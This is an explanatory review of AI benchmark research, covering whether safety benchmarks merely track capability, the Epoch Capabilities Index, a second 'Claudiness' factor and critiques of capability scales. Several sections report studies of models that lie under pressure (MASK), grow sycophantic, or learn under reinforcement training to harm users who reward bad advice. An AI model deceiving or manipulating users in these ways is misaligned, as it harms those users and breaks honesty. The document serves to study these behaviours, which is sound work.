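The evidence that RMS calibration error is independent of accuracy is weaker. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.48 on PIQA and 0.39 on MedQA, and PIQA was the only one of the three datasets above the paper's threshold of 0.40. The correlations fell to −0.07 and 0.31 after temperature tuning, which rescales a model's confidence to match its accuracy better. RMS calibration error can correlate with accuracy even though its formula has no separate term for accuracy, because developers of more accurate models may also calibrate them better.

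Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on one model, where accuracy stays much the same, but they object to using it to compare different models.

### Comparisons within a benchmark

Some benchmarks without such a formula still allow a useful comparison. BBQ, which tests reliance on stereotypes, has two kinds of questions. The ambiguous ones don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that names a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The disambiguated ones contain the answer. Among chat models, the capabilities correlation was 0.77 for the disambiguated questions and −0.37 for the ambiguous ones. Both kinds cover the same topics, so the difference probably comes from reading comprehension, which is all a model needs to answer the disambiguated questions.

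AdvGLUE tests robustness by altering the questions in GLUE with typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences. Its capabilities correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the original GLUE questions, so making the questions adversarial did not reduce the correlation. AdvGLUE++, which uses stronger attacks, had a correlation of 0.46.

The way researchers mark answers can affect the correlation as much as the questions they ask. The correlation of 0.81 for TruthfulQA comes from the multiple-choice version. When chat models wrote their own answers and another model judged whether these were true, the correlation was only 0.33. But a model can score well this way by declining to comment. When answers also had to be informative to count, the correlation rose to 0.73. Because the result depends on whether an evasive answer counts as a good one, it is too simple to say that TruthfulQA measures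 capability.

Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more closely than tests of propensities (how a model tends to behave) do. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, which a model can do without acting on it. *PropensityBench* (2025) fits this pattern. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between users' ratings of models and how safely the models behaved as agents. But Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction without measuring the correlation with capability.

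Some of the same researchers later tried to build a test that separates honesty from knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions in a neutral way to find out what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. For example, a model might know that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% but deny it when writing for someone who would benefit from a lower figure. The test counts this as a lie because the model contradicted its own belief. An honest mistake lowers a model's accuracy but not its honesty score. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty.

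That result suggests that the two properties are different, but it does not show that greater capability makes models dishonest. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie, including those where it evades the question or has no consistent belief. A model that knows little therefore has fewer chances to lie, which would by itself produce part of the negative correlation.

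### Too weak to be harmful

Weak models can also look safe on tests of harmful behaviour. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares models trained by AI agents, a base model scored well on MASK and on FORTRESS, another safety test, because it seldom answered coherently. It scored 16.9 on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so lower is safer. Three of the trained models refused about as often as the base model (54% to 64% of the time, compared with its 61%) but scored between 31 and 44, so most of the difference must have come from the quality of the harmful answers.

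This probably explains much of the contrast between base and chat models on jailbreaks. Base models are not trained to refuse harmful requests, so when a weak one fails to help, it is mainly because it lacks the ability. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation with capability of −0.79 among base models but −0.31 among chat models, perhaps because refusal training reduced the harm that the stronger chat models would otherwise have done. Even for harmful requests with no jailbreak, the correlation was −0.66 for base models and −0.18 for chat models.

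The difference between −0.79 and −0.31 is about 2.4 standard errors, assuming the two groups of models are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For some benchmarks, the sign also changes. The correlation for the ambiguous BBQ questions was 0.31 for base models and −0.37 for chat models, and for CrowS-Pairs, another test of stereotypes, it was −0.32 for base models and 0.29 for chat models. These sign changes are less certain, because the paper contains dozens of such comparisons and a few large differences would arise by chance.

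Ren and colleagues say their analysis does not change markedly when they use base models. That is true of TruthfulQA, GPQA, sycophancy and WMDP, but not of jailbreaks or some of the bias tests. A capabilities correlation depends on the models tested as well as the benchmark, so it can change when developers train models differently, even if the benchmark stays the same.

### Safety training as a hidden cause

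In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a reader called shash42 pointed out a possible confounder. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have used newer safety methods, so a safety benchmark could correlate with capability even if capability itself did nothing for safety. The reader added that someone could lower this correlation on purpose by including more models with extra safety training.

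Adamk, a co-author, agreed that a correlation does not show an intrinsic or causal connection, because it depends on the choice of models and benchmarks. Adamk called correlations "a practical starting point" for finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for this kind of confounding. The team took 11 of the smaller chat models from the safetywashing study and trained them further to please simulated users. Half of the users gave high ratings to responses that were bad for them, such as encouragement to start smoking. The team then measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others.

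When the models acted as life coaches, the more capable ones tended to be less harmful, with a correlation of −0.63 between the capabilities score and harm. Chat models with 7 billion parameters showed little or no harmful behaviour, but two base models of that size became about as harmful as the smallest chat models when trained in the same way. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training, and not size alone, made the larger chat models less harmful.

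The correlation between capability and harm also depended on the situation. It was 0.90 when the models gave advice as general-purpose chatbots and 0.76 when they discussed politics, where the harm was telling users what they wanted to hear. Presenting the general-purpose chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the tendency for larger models to behave worse. With only 11 models, the exact correlations are uncertain, but the general-purpose and therapist results are too far apart to be the same relationship.

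Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether seven of the safety measures from the 2024 study could predict which models would become harmful. Most could not, including those for jailbreaks and stereotypes, so a benchmark can be distinct from capability and still not predict this kind of harm. Sycophancy scores did predict harm by the general-purpose chatbots, with a correlation of −0.87, but part of this may reflect capability, since more capable models are also more sycophantic.

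*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports another correlation that nearly disappears after an adjustment. Across ten models tested in ten languages, higher MMLU accuracy went with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). Subtracting the average for each model and each language shrank the correlation to −0.03. The original correlation therefore came from general differences between models and between languages, which might include safety training as well as ability. A model unusually good at one language was not noticeably harder to attack in it. However, the adjustment also removes most of the differences in ability, so it cannot show that ability has no effect.

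adamk suggested calculating correlations only among models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within one model family. An earlier draft of the study emphasized this more. Comparing models with similar safety training should reduce confounding, but it leaves fewer models. The largest family in the chat sample, Qwen-1.5, has eight. With that many, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from −0.45 to 0.87, so only very strong correlations would be detectable.

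### The sign of the correlation

Judged only by the strength of its correlation with the capabilities score, WMDP is one of the purest capability measures in the study. It uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack. Among chat models, accuracy across all its questions had a correlation of 0.89 with the score, higher than that of nine of the 12 benchmarks that make up the score. Models that have learned more in general have evidently learned more about these subjects too.

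Yet Ren and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like WMDP are generally not prone to safetywashing, because safety researchers reverse the score so that a more capable model looks less safe. A developer could not present a larger model as progress on WMDP, since it would normally do worse. To improve the score, the developer has to suppress the dangerous knowledge, for example by "unlearning", which aims to remove specific knowledge from a model while leaving the rest.

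The strength of a benchmark's correlation with the capability score, ignoring its sign, helps show whether the benchmark measures something other than capability. By this standard, WMDP has very poor discriminant validity, but this hardly matters if its purpose is to detect dangerous knowledge. Whether developers can misuse a benchmark for publicity is a separate question, and it depends on the sign as well, because only a positive correlation lets a developer get a better result on the benchmark by improving capability alone.

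The same distinction applies to sycophancy. In their discussion of machine ethics, Ren and colleagues include sycophancy's correlation of −0.67 with the capability score among the "low" ones, which makes sense only if "low" means far from strongly positive. Its absolute value is as large as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. Because the correlation is negative, sycophancy may get worse as models improve, which is a good reason to work on it.

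The sign of the correlation can also change. Shash42 pointed out that if developers start to use unlearning in their most capable models, WMDP will correlate positively with the score. A rule based on correlation would then class WMDP as prone to safetywashing, even though its questions had not changed and the correlation came from the success of a safety technique.

### Safety that improves with capability

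A property can depend on capability and still matter for safety. A medical assistant that invents fewer drug interactions is safer for patients, even if the improvement came entirely from a larger model. Ren and colleagues do not deny this, but they argue that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will remain as models improve. If a benchmark measures a real safety property and correlates strongly with capability, they expect the problem to shrink anyway as developers build better models.

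They call this a "bitter lesson", after an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that methods that make good use of growing compute eventually overtake methods designed to get the most from a fixed amount. Similarly, a clever fix for a safety problem in today's models may be wasted effort if the next generation will not have the problem.

This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it needs more than a correlation. A Spearman correlation shows that stronger models do better, but not how much better or whether they are good enough. If a model's rate of dangerous errors falls from 10% to 9% to 8% over three generations, the correlation with capability is perfect, yet at that rate the problem would take a long time to disappear. The relationship also may not last. The post acknowledges that TruthfulQA was less correlated with scale among weaker models. *The MASK Benchmark*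 reports that larger models at first did worse because they repeated misconceptions more often, and that still larger ones later reversed the trend. The post predicts a similar change for sycophancy.

A high correlation can even be a sign of success. Ren and colleagues say that the ideal is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If developers adopted such a technique for resistance to jailbreaks, stronger models would resist jailbreaks better, and the capabilities correlation would rise. A benchmark that never measured safety can also have a high correlation. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to know what the benchmark tests and how developers trained the models.

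### Correlation and slope

If all models score nearly the same on a safety benchmark, a developer has little improvement to advertise, even if the correlation is strong. For this reason, Ren and colleagues say that a benchmark can be used for safetywashing when both its correlation and its slope are high. They mention slopes for a few benchmarks but do not define slope in their methods. For TruthfulQA, they give slopes of 38.2 for chat models and 30.8 for base models. These can't be percentage points per unit of the capabilities score, because the chat models' capabilities scores span more than 12 units, and a rise of 38.2 points per unit over that range would far exceed 100 points.

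Another reader of the forum post, nostalgebraist, asked what the slope added. If it means the slope of an ordinary regression line, then

slope = Pearson correlation × (standard deviation of the safety score ÷ standard deviation of the capabilities score)

The capabilities scores are the same for every safety benchmark, so once you know the correlation, the slope only adds information about how much the models' safety scores vary. If two benchmarks both correlate at 0.8 with capability but have standard deviations of 10 points and 1 point, a model one standard deviation more capable than another would be expected to score 8 points higher on the first and 0.8 points higher on the second. Nostalgebraist suggested reporting the variance directly or using only the slope, since safetywashing requires a score that rises a lot with capability.

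Adamk replied that the team had not thought closely about whether correlation or variance was better, and had focused on correlations to have one standard measure for all benchmarks. Adamk agreed that variance was a more natural way to make the point. If weak and strong models score about the same, a method aimed at safety will usually change scores much more than extra capability would, so the two effects are easier to tell apart. But adamk said this is not always true, and that scores may vary little for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

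The slope is more useful than the correlation for judging how much a developer could raise a safety score through capability alone, but it is harder to compare across benchmarks with different units, such as percentages and ratings. Reporting both, along with the range of scores, would take almost no extra work.

### Diagnosis and optimisation

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* distinguishes between two uses of benchmarks. A "diagnostic" benchmark checks whether models have reached some level of capability, such as the ability to help with a biological attack. A "hill-climbing" benchmark is one whose score researchers try to raise. The paper limits its criticism to hill-climbing benchmarks. A diagnostic benchmark for a dangerous capability should correlate with capability, and a low correlation would be a reason to doubt the benchmark.

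Many benchmarks can serve both purposes, so the distinction depends on how people use them. WMDP can warn that a model has dangerous knowledge, and researchers can also use it as a target when they develop unlearning methods. GPQA was meant for research on supervision, in which researchers could keep the model the same and compare ways of supervising it. The correlation of 0.78 would not bias that comparison, because the model does not change. The Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model for the same reason. GPQA would be misleading only if someone treated a stronger model's higher score as progress in supervision.

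Ren and colleagues doubt that asking researchers to use the existing benchmarks properly would work, because such norms have been weak in the past. Early research on whether image-recognition models could cope with corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general performance, but later work moved towards metrics that did not. The BBQ paper presented the disambiguated questions as a point of comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind still reported results on them as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Norms have held better in research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, where researchers commonly compare methods on the same model.

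Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of new safety benchmarks report the capabilities correlation and, where possible, design the scoring so that greater capability alone cannot raise a model's score. They also recommend recalculating the correlation when developers adopt new training techniques.

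## Epoch AI's capability index and its second dimension

Principal component analysis needs a score in every cell of the benchmark matrix. Ren and colleagues ran all the tests themselves, but nobody has done this for every important model of the past few years. Few people test old models on new benchmarks, and testing new models on old benchmarks is often pointless because they would get nearly everything right.

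The research organisation Epoch AI avoids this problem with item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each language model one number, estimated from whichever scores are available. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the underlying formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is 19% of the possible scores, or about seven per model.

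### Capability, difficulty and slope

The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the same logistic function that Ruan and colleagues used to predict new tasks. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model's capability has to rise by about 35 index points to take its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 more sharply, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capability.

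A small example shows how the method handles missing scores. Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both with a slope of 0.1. Model X has a score only on the easy one, model Z only on the hard one, and model Y on both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not tested (predicted 5%) | 130 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 150 |
| Z | Not tested (predicted 95%) | 50% | 160 |

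Solving the formula for C − D gives C − D = ln(p/(1 − p))/α, where p is the model's score. Model Y is therefore 20 points above the easy benchmark and 10 points below the hard one, so the two benchmarks are 30 points apart. X is level with the easy benchmark and Z is level with the hard one, so Z is 30 points more capable than X, even though they have no benchmark in common.

The benchmark scores determine only relative positions. If you add 50 to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes, the formula's predictions stay the same. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as the example does with X and Y. Because the scale is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130.

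Real scores never agree this neatly, so a computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together fit them best. Ho and colleagues minimised the squared errors, with a small penalty on large values. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later version that estimates a range of plausible values for each model. Both versions leave missing scores out of the fit.

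PCA, by contrast, needs the gaps filled first. This hardly mattered for Ruan and colleagues, who had scores for more than 99% of the cells. With 81% of the scores missing, most of the table would be guesses. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that filling a sparse table like this roughly doubled the errors of component-based predictions.

The index still works only if whether a score is missing doesn't depend on how well the model did. If a developer publishes only the benchmarks on which its model did unusually well, the index will overestimate the model's capability. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and reduces it by running some tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which report bad results as well as good ones.

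### How many scores are enough

Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for the range of possible scores on each benchmark. Scores near either end contain little information about capability. If a benchmark has a noise level of s at a score of 50%, the error in a capability estimated from a single score p is roughly

2s / (α√(p(1 − p)))

With a slope of 0.1 and noise of 5 percentage points, the formula gives an error of 2 index points for a score of 50%, 3.3 for 90% and 10 for 99%. It also shows why steep, reliable benchmarks influence the index most.

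This makes the index less vulnerable to saturation than PCA on standardised scores, because it gives little weight to small differences between models that all score nearly 100%. But the curve is also flat near zero, so when nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, it is impossible to estimate from the data how far its difficulty exceeds the models' capabilities. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

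Near-duplicate benchmarks distort both methods. The index treats each benchmark as one test, so splitting MMLU in half would double its weight without adding any questions.

### Benchmarks and leading scores

Ho and colleagues list the following benchmarks, grouped here by subject.

| Area | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Adversarial NLI, CommonSenseQA 2, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SuperGLUE, WinoGrande |
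| Knowledge and science | ARC Challenge, GPQA Diamond, MMLU, ScienceQA, TriviaQA |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath, GSM8K, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME |
| Reasoning | ARC-AGI, BIG-Bench Hard, LiveBench, SimpleBench |
| Programming and design | Aider polyglot, CadEval, GSO-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal Bench, WeirdML |
| Agents and games | Balrog, Cybench, DeepResearch Bench, Factorio Learning Environment, OSUniverse, OSWorld, The Agent Company |
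| Images and video | GeoBench, VideoMME, Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT) |
| Long texts and writing | Fiction.liveBench, Lech Mazur Writing |

The range of benchmarks is much wider than in the safetywashing study, which had no tests of programming or agents. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the total at 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions in July.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place in 2026 with a score of 166. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Given the slopes above, a model at 166 should score about 84% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI. A model at 164 should score only about 2 points lower on WeirdML and 1 point lower on ARC-AGI.

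Such a small lead may not be real. For an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The models' ranking also depends on the subject. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, scaled so that a model with a mathematics score of 170 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

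By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the organisation's standard for its employees. The index shows which model is ahead, but not whether that model is good enough for a particular job.

### Burnham's second component

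The index assumes that one number can describe a model, so it cannot count dimensions as factor analysis does. One way to check this assumption is to compare the index's predictions with actual scores. Ho and colleagues found that the predictions explained 81% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, though this slightly overstates the fit because the same scores were used to make the estimates. They also found systematic errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

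Epoch AI has also calculated rank correlations between 17 of its benchmarks, with a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. That small gap supports a strong general factor. But some pairs had only five models in common, and a correlation of 0.73 from five models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.56 to 0.99. Epoch AI adds that a wide range of model release dates raises the correlations.

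Burnham (2025), in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, ran PCA on the data behind the index to look for further dimensions. Burnham kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used the best result for models tested with several reasoning settings. Burnham filled in each missing score by averaging the scores on that benchmark of the five models with the most similar results on other benchmarks. Burnham averaged log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of percentages, and gave more similar models more weight.

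The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive. The table shows the largest weights on each component. Their squares make up about 80% of the sum of all the squared weights.

| Area | Benchmark | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and games | The Agent Company | – | 0.42 |
| Agents and games | OSUniverse | – | 0.37 |
| Agents and games | OSWorld | – | 0.35 |
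| Agents and games | Factorio Learning Environment | – | 0.33 |
| Agents and games | Balrog | 0.27 | – |
| Programming and design | Aider polyglot | 0.29 | – |
| Programming and design | WeirdML | 0.26 | – |
| Programming and design | CadEval | 0.24 | – |
| Programming and design | SWE-bench Verified | 0.23 | – |
| Programming and design | GSO-Bench | 0.22 | – |
| Knowledge and science | GPQA Diamond | 0.30 | – |
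| Reasoning | LiveBench | 0.27 | – |
| Reasoning | SimpleBench | 0.27 | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS Mock AIME | 0.28 | – |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 0.25 | – |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 0.19 | −0.26 |
| Images and video | VPCT | – | −0.28 |
| Images and video | VideoMME | – | −0.35 |

PC1 accounts for half of the variance, which is less than the rank correlations would suggest. If 17 benchmarks correlated at 0.73 on average, it would account for at least 75%. Burnham left the older benchmarks out of the table, which narrowed the range of models, and filling so many gaps probably weakened some of the correlations.

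The second component, which Burnham called "Claudiness", gives high scores to models that are good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham showed the weights to a colleague, who recognised the pattern as Claude. The five models with the highest scores were all from Anthropic: two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o.

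The second component was borderline significant in parallel analysis, but that is not a strong reason to dismiss it, because the method tends to miss real factors when the first is very large. A bigger worry is how Burnham filled in missing scores. A Claude model's nearest neighbours are probably other Claude models, so a missing score for one may be largely copied from theirs. That could make developers' models look more distinctive than they are. But the errors that Ho and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench follow much the same pattern, and their method did not fill in missing scores. The 2026 scores for mathematics and software engineering also fit the pattern.

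### One ability or many investments

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component, and scores would rise together under either one. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of this work at once.

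AI's history contains examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict text from the web, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks at once.

Burnham considers Claudiness "a bit of evidence" for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised data, such as practice environments for particular industries, which would be wasteful if improvement in one area reliably spread to the rest. But even this is inconclusive, since developers might buy such data and find that it helps with other tasks too.

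The two explanations could also both be true. A model could have a strong general ability and still benefit from extra training in one area, much as a gifted student does better in the subjects they study most. Claudiness rules out only the extreme version of the deep world, in which developers cannot change a model's profile at all.

Burnham proposes testing the explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data. If one general ability drives performance on all benchmarks, scores on this one should still correlate with the general component. If developers have to work on each ability separately, none will have worked on this one, and the correlation should be weak. It is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them,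 so the well-known ones may be a biased sample.

The answer also matters for safety benchmarks. A benchmark that tracks general capability should continue to do so in the deep world, but in the contingent world the correlation could disappear if developers changed what they funded.

### Four abilities and human test-takers

A single index works less well when it has to cover people as well as models. On ARC-AGI, graduates in science and engineering score about 98%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, highly educated people from other fields score about 22%, which is slightly worse than guessing. Many models score higher on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI, so no single ranking of difficulty can fit both people and models.

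In 2026, researchers therefore extended the index to four abilities, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). They also included groups of humans as test-takers. Each benchmark has a weight for every ability, and a model's strength in one ability can offset weakness in another.

The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than the single index. However, it treated the same model with different reasoning settings as separate models, so the remaining data often contained a near-copy of a held-out score. This may have favoured the more flexible version. Only 6% of the cells had scores, and repeated runs produced different abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything and that new releases in a model family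 usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. None of the leading models had been run on the tests that define legacy QA most clearly, so their scores for that ability came mainly from the assumptions. The work is good evidence that comparing models with people requires more than one score, but weak evidence that it requires exactly four.

### Why the intervals are not equal

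Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A scale with equal intervals is called an interval scale. Celsius is one, because a degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. Without one, it makes little sense to ask whether progress is speeding up.

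Lewis's main objection is that the index's intervals come from Epoch AI's choice of a logistic curve. On that curve, raising a benchmark score from 80% to 90% takes twice as large a gain in capability as raising it from 50% to 60%. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the two gains would be equal. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues tried both, the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variance and the straight line 86.8%, so the data cannot determine how large the intervals are.

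Changes in the benchmarks make this worse. If models start to improve more slowly just as researchers introduce benchmarks that are more sensitive to small differences in ability, scores could keep rising at the same rate. The index can separate the two effects only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis doubts that this is true of tests as different as chess puzzles and science questions. If you drop the assumption and require only that better models score higher, you can recover the order of the models but not the distances between them.

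Lewis applies this to Epoch AI's finding that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Developers were starting to release reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but researchers were also introducing many benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suited those models. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Lewis says this is far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could produce the same data. Epoch AI points to a similar acceleration in time horizons, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, but Lewis thinks a shift from easier to harder tests could also explain that acceleration.

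Ho and colleagues also found reasons for caution in their own checks. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method for detecting accelerations still reported one 38% of the time on average. Their index also put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggested sparse data on the older models as one explanation. Lewis replies that there was never any reason to expect the intervals to match people's impressions.

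### What survives in a rank correlation

The objection matters much less for rank correlations, because they use only order. Stretching the top half of the index's scale to ten times its length would not change its Spearman correlation with a safety benchmark. Doubts about the intervals of the finished score therefore don't affect the capabilities correlation. Lewis also reports that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks on it, so replacing the values with ranks would change little in practice.

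The scale of the benchmark scores that go into the index can still affect how models are ordered. Suppose model A scores 50% and 90% on two equally difficult benchmarks, while model B scores 72% on both. B has the higher average score, 72% to 70%, but A has the higher average log-odds, 1.10 to 0.94, and averaging log-odds is closer to what the index does. The capabilities score has the same weakness because it is a weighted sum of standardised percentages. Converting the results to ranks at the end does not remove this effect. The choice of scale should matter mainly for closely matched models with different strengths.

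The choice of benchmarks can also change how models rank. Lewis notes that adding difficult programming benchmarks makes the general scale favour models that are good at programming. GPT-6 Astra is ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 is ahead in software engineering, so their order on a general index depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind it contains.

Claims about amounts are much less reliable. For example, the slope of scores on a safety benchmark against the capabilities score depends on how far apart the scale places the models.

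### Perplexity as an alternative

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (late 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict the next piece of an unfamiliar text and requires no benchmark questions. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss. On OpenAI's test text, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. Pachocki expects perplexity to remain informative as benchmarks saturate.

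Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is a useful research tool but leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149). Loss and the index therefore rank those two models in opposite orders, and stretching either scale would not change that.

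## Whether the factor is only model size or training exposure

Larger language models do better on almost every benchmark, so scores on different benchmarks will have strong positive correlations in a table that mixes small and large models. Kearns argues that the general factors found in such tables mostly reflect model size. Training exposure is another possible cause. Only some developers train their models on material that resembles benchmark questions, which could raise those models' scores on many benchmarks at once.

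Even if size causes the factor, the factor may still describe a real ability. Suppose a researcher tests children aged 5 to 15 on vocabulary, arithmetic and drawing. The scores will correlate strongly because children improve at all three as they grow. Among children of the same age, the correlations will be weaker, and any that remain need another explanation. But 15-year-olds really are better than 5-year-olds at all three. Size could likewise make models better at many tasks, whether it raises one underlying ability or many separate ones.

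### Removing the effect of parameter count

Kearns took scores from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped accepting models in March 2025. Of its 4,576 models, 181 had incomplete results. The remaining 4,395 ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The tests were 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and working out which shape a piece of drawing code produces.

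The mean Spearman correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Two subtasks that involve looking up facts in a list correlated at 0.93, while judging statements about sport and working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11.

To remove the effect of size, Kearns fitted a curve to each subtask:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

Here n is the number of parameters and c is the score a model would get by guessing. As in Epoch AI's index, the curve also has a difficulty (β) and a slope (α). It explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask.

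Kearns then correlated the residuals, the differences between the models' actual scores and the scores the curve predicts from their size. The mean correlation fell to 0.48 and the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore accounts for about a quarter of the mean correlation and a fifth of the eigenvalue, so most of the common factor remains.

These figures fit together. If size explains a share s of the variance in each of two tests that correlate at r, and affects both in the same direction, the correlation left after removing size is

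(r − s) / (1 − s)

If two tests correlate at r = 0.64 and model size explains 31% of the variance in each, the correlation after controlling for size is 0.48. Size would have to explain 64% of the variance in both tests to remove the correlation, and it did not explain that much in any of the 19 tests.

Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, however, because it ignores the amount of training text. Pythia 12B has about 50% more parameters than Llama-3 8B, but Llama-3 8B took about 33 times as much compute to train. Removing the effect of compute might therefore have lowered the correlations further.

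Kearns also kept near-copies, which Ilić and Gignac had removed, although at least 332 of the original 4,576 models are derived from Qwen2.5-14B alone.

### Putting size into the factor model

Kearns next compared ordinary factor analysis with a "structured capabilities" model, which adds an equation for each factor:

Fₖ = wₖ log n + εₖ

Fₖ is a language model's score on factor k, wₖ is the effect of size on that factor, and εₖ is the part of the score that size does not explain. Size can affect benchmark scores only through the factors. All the versions had five factors, the number indicated by parallel analysis.

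The structured model also transforms the scores, because a score that follows an S-shaped curve does not rise in a straight line with ability. Apart from a change of scale, the transformed score is

log( (b − c) / (1 − b) )

where b is the original score. On a subtask with two options, c is 50%. Going from 75% to 80% then adds 0.41 to the transformed score, and going from 90% to 95% adds 0.81. The transformation therefore gives more weight to differences between models that are close to the maximum.

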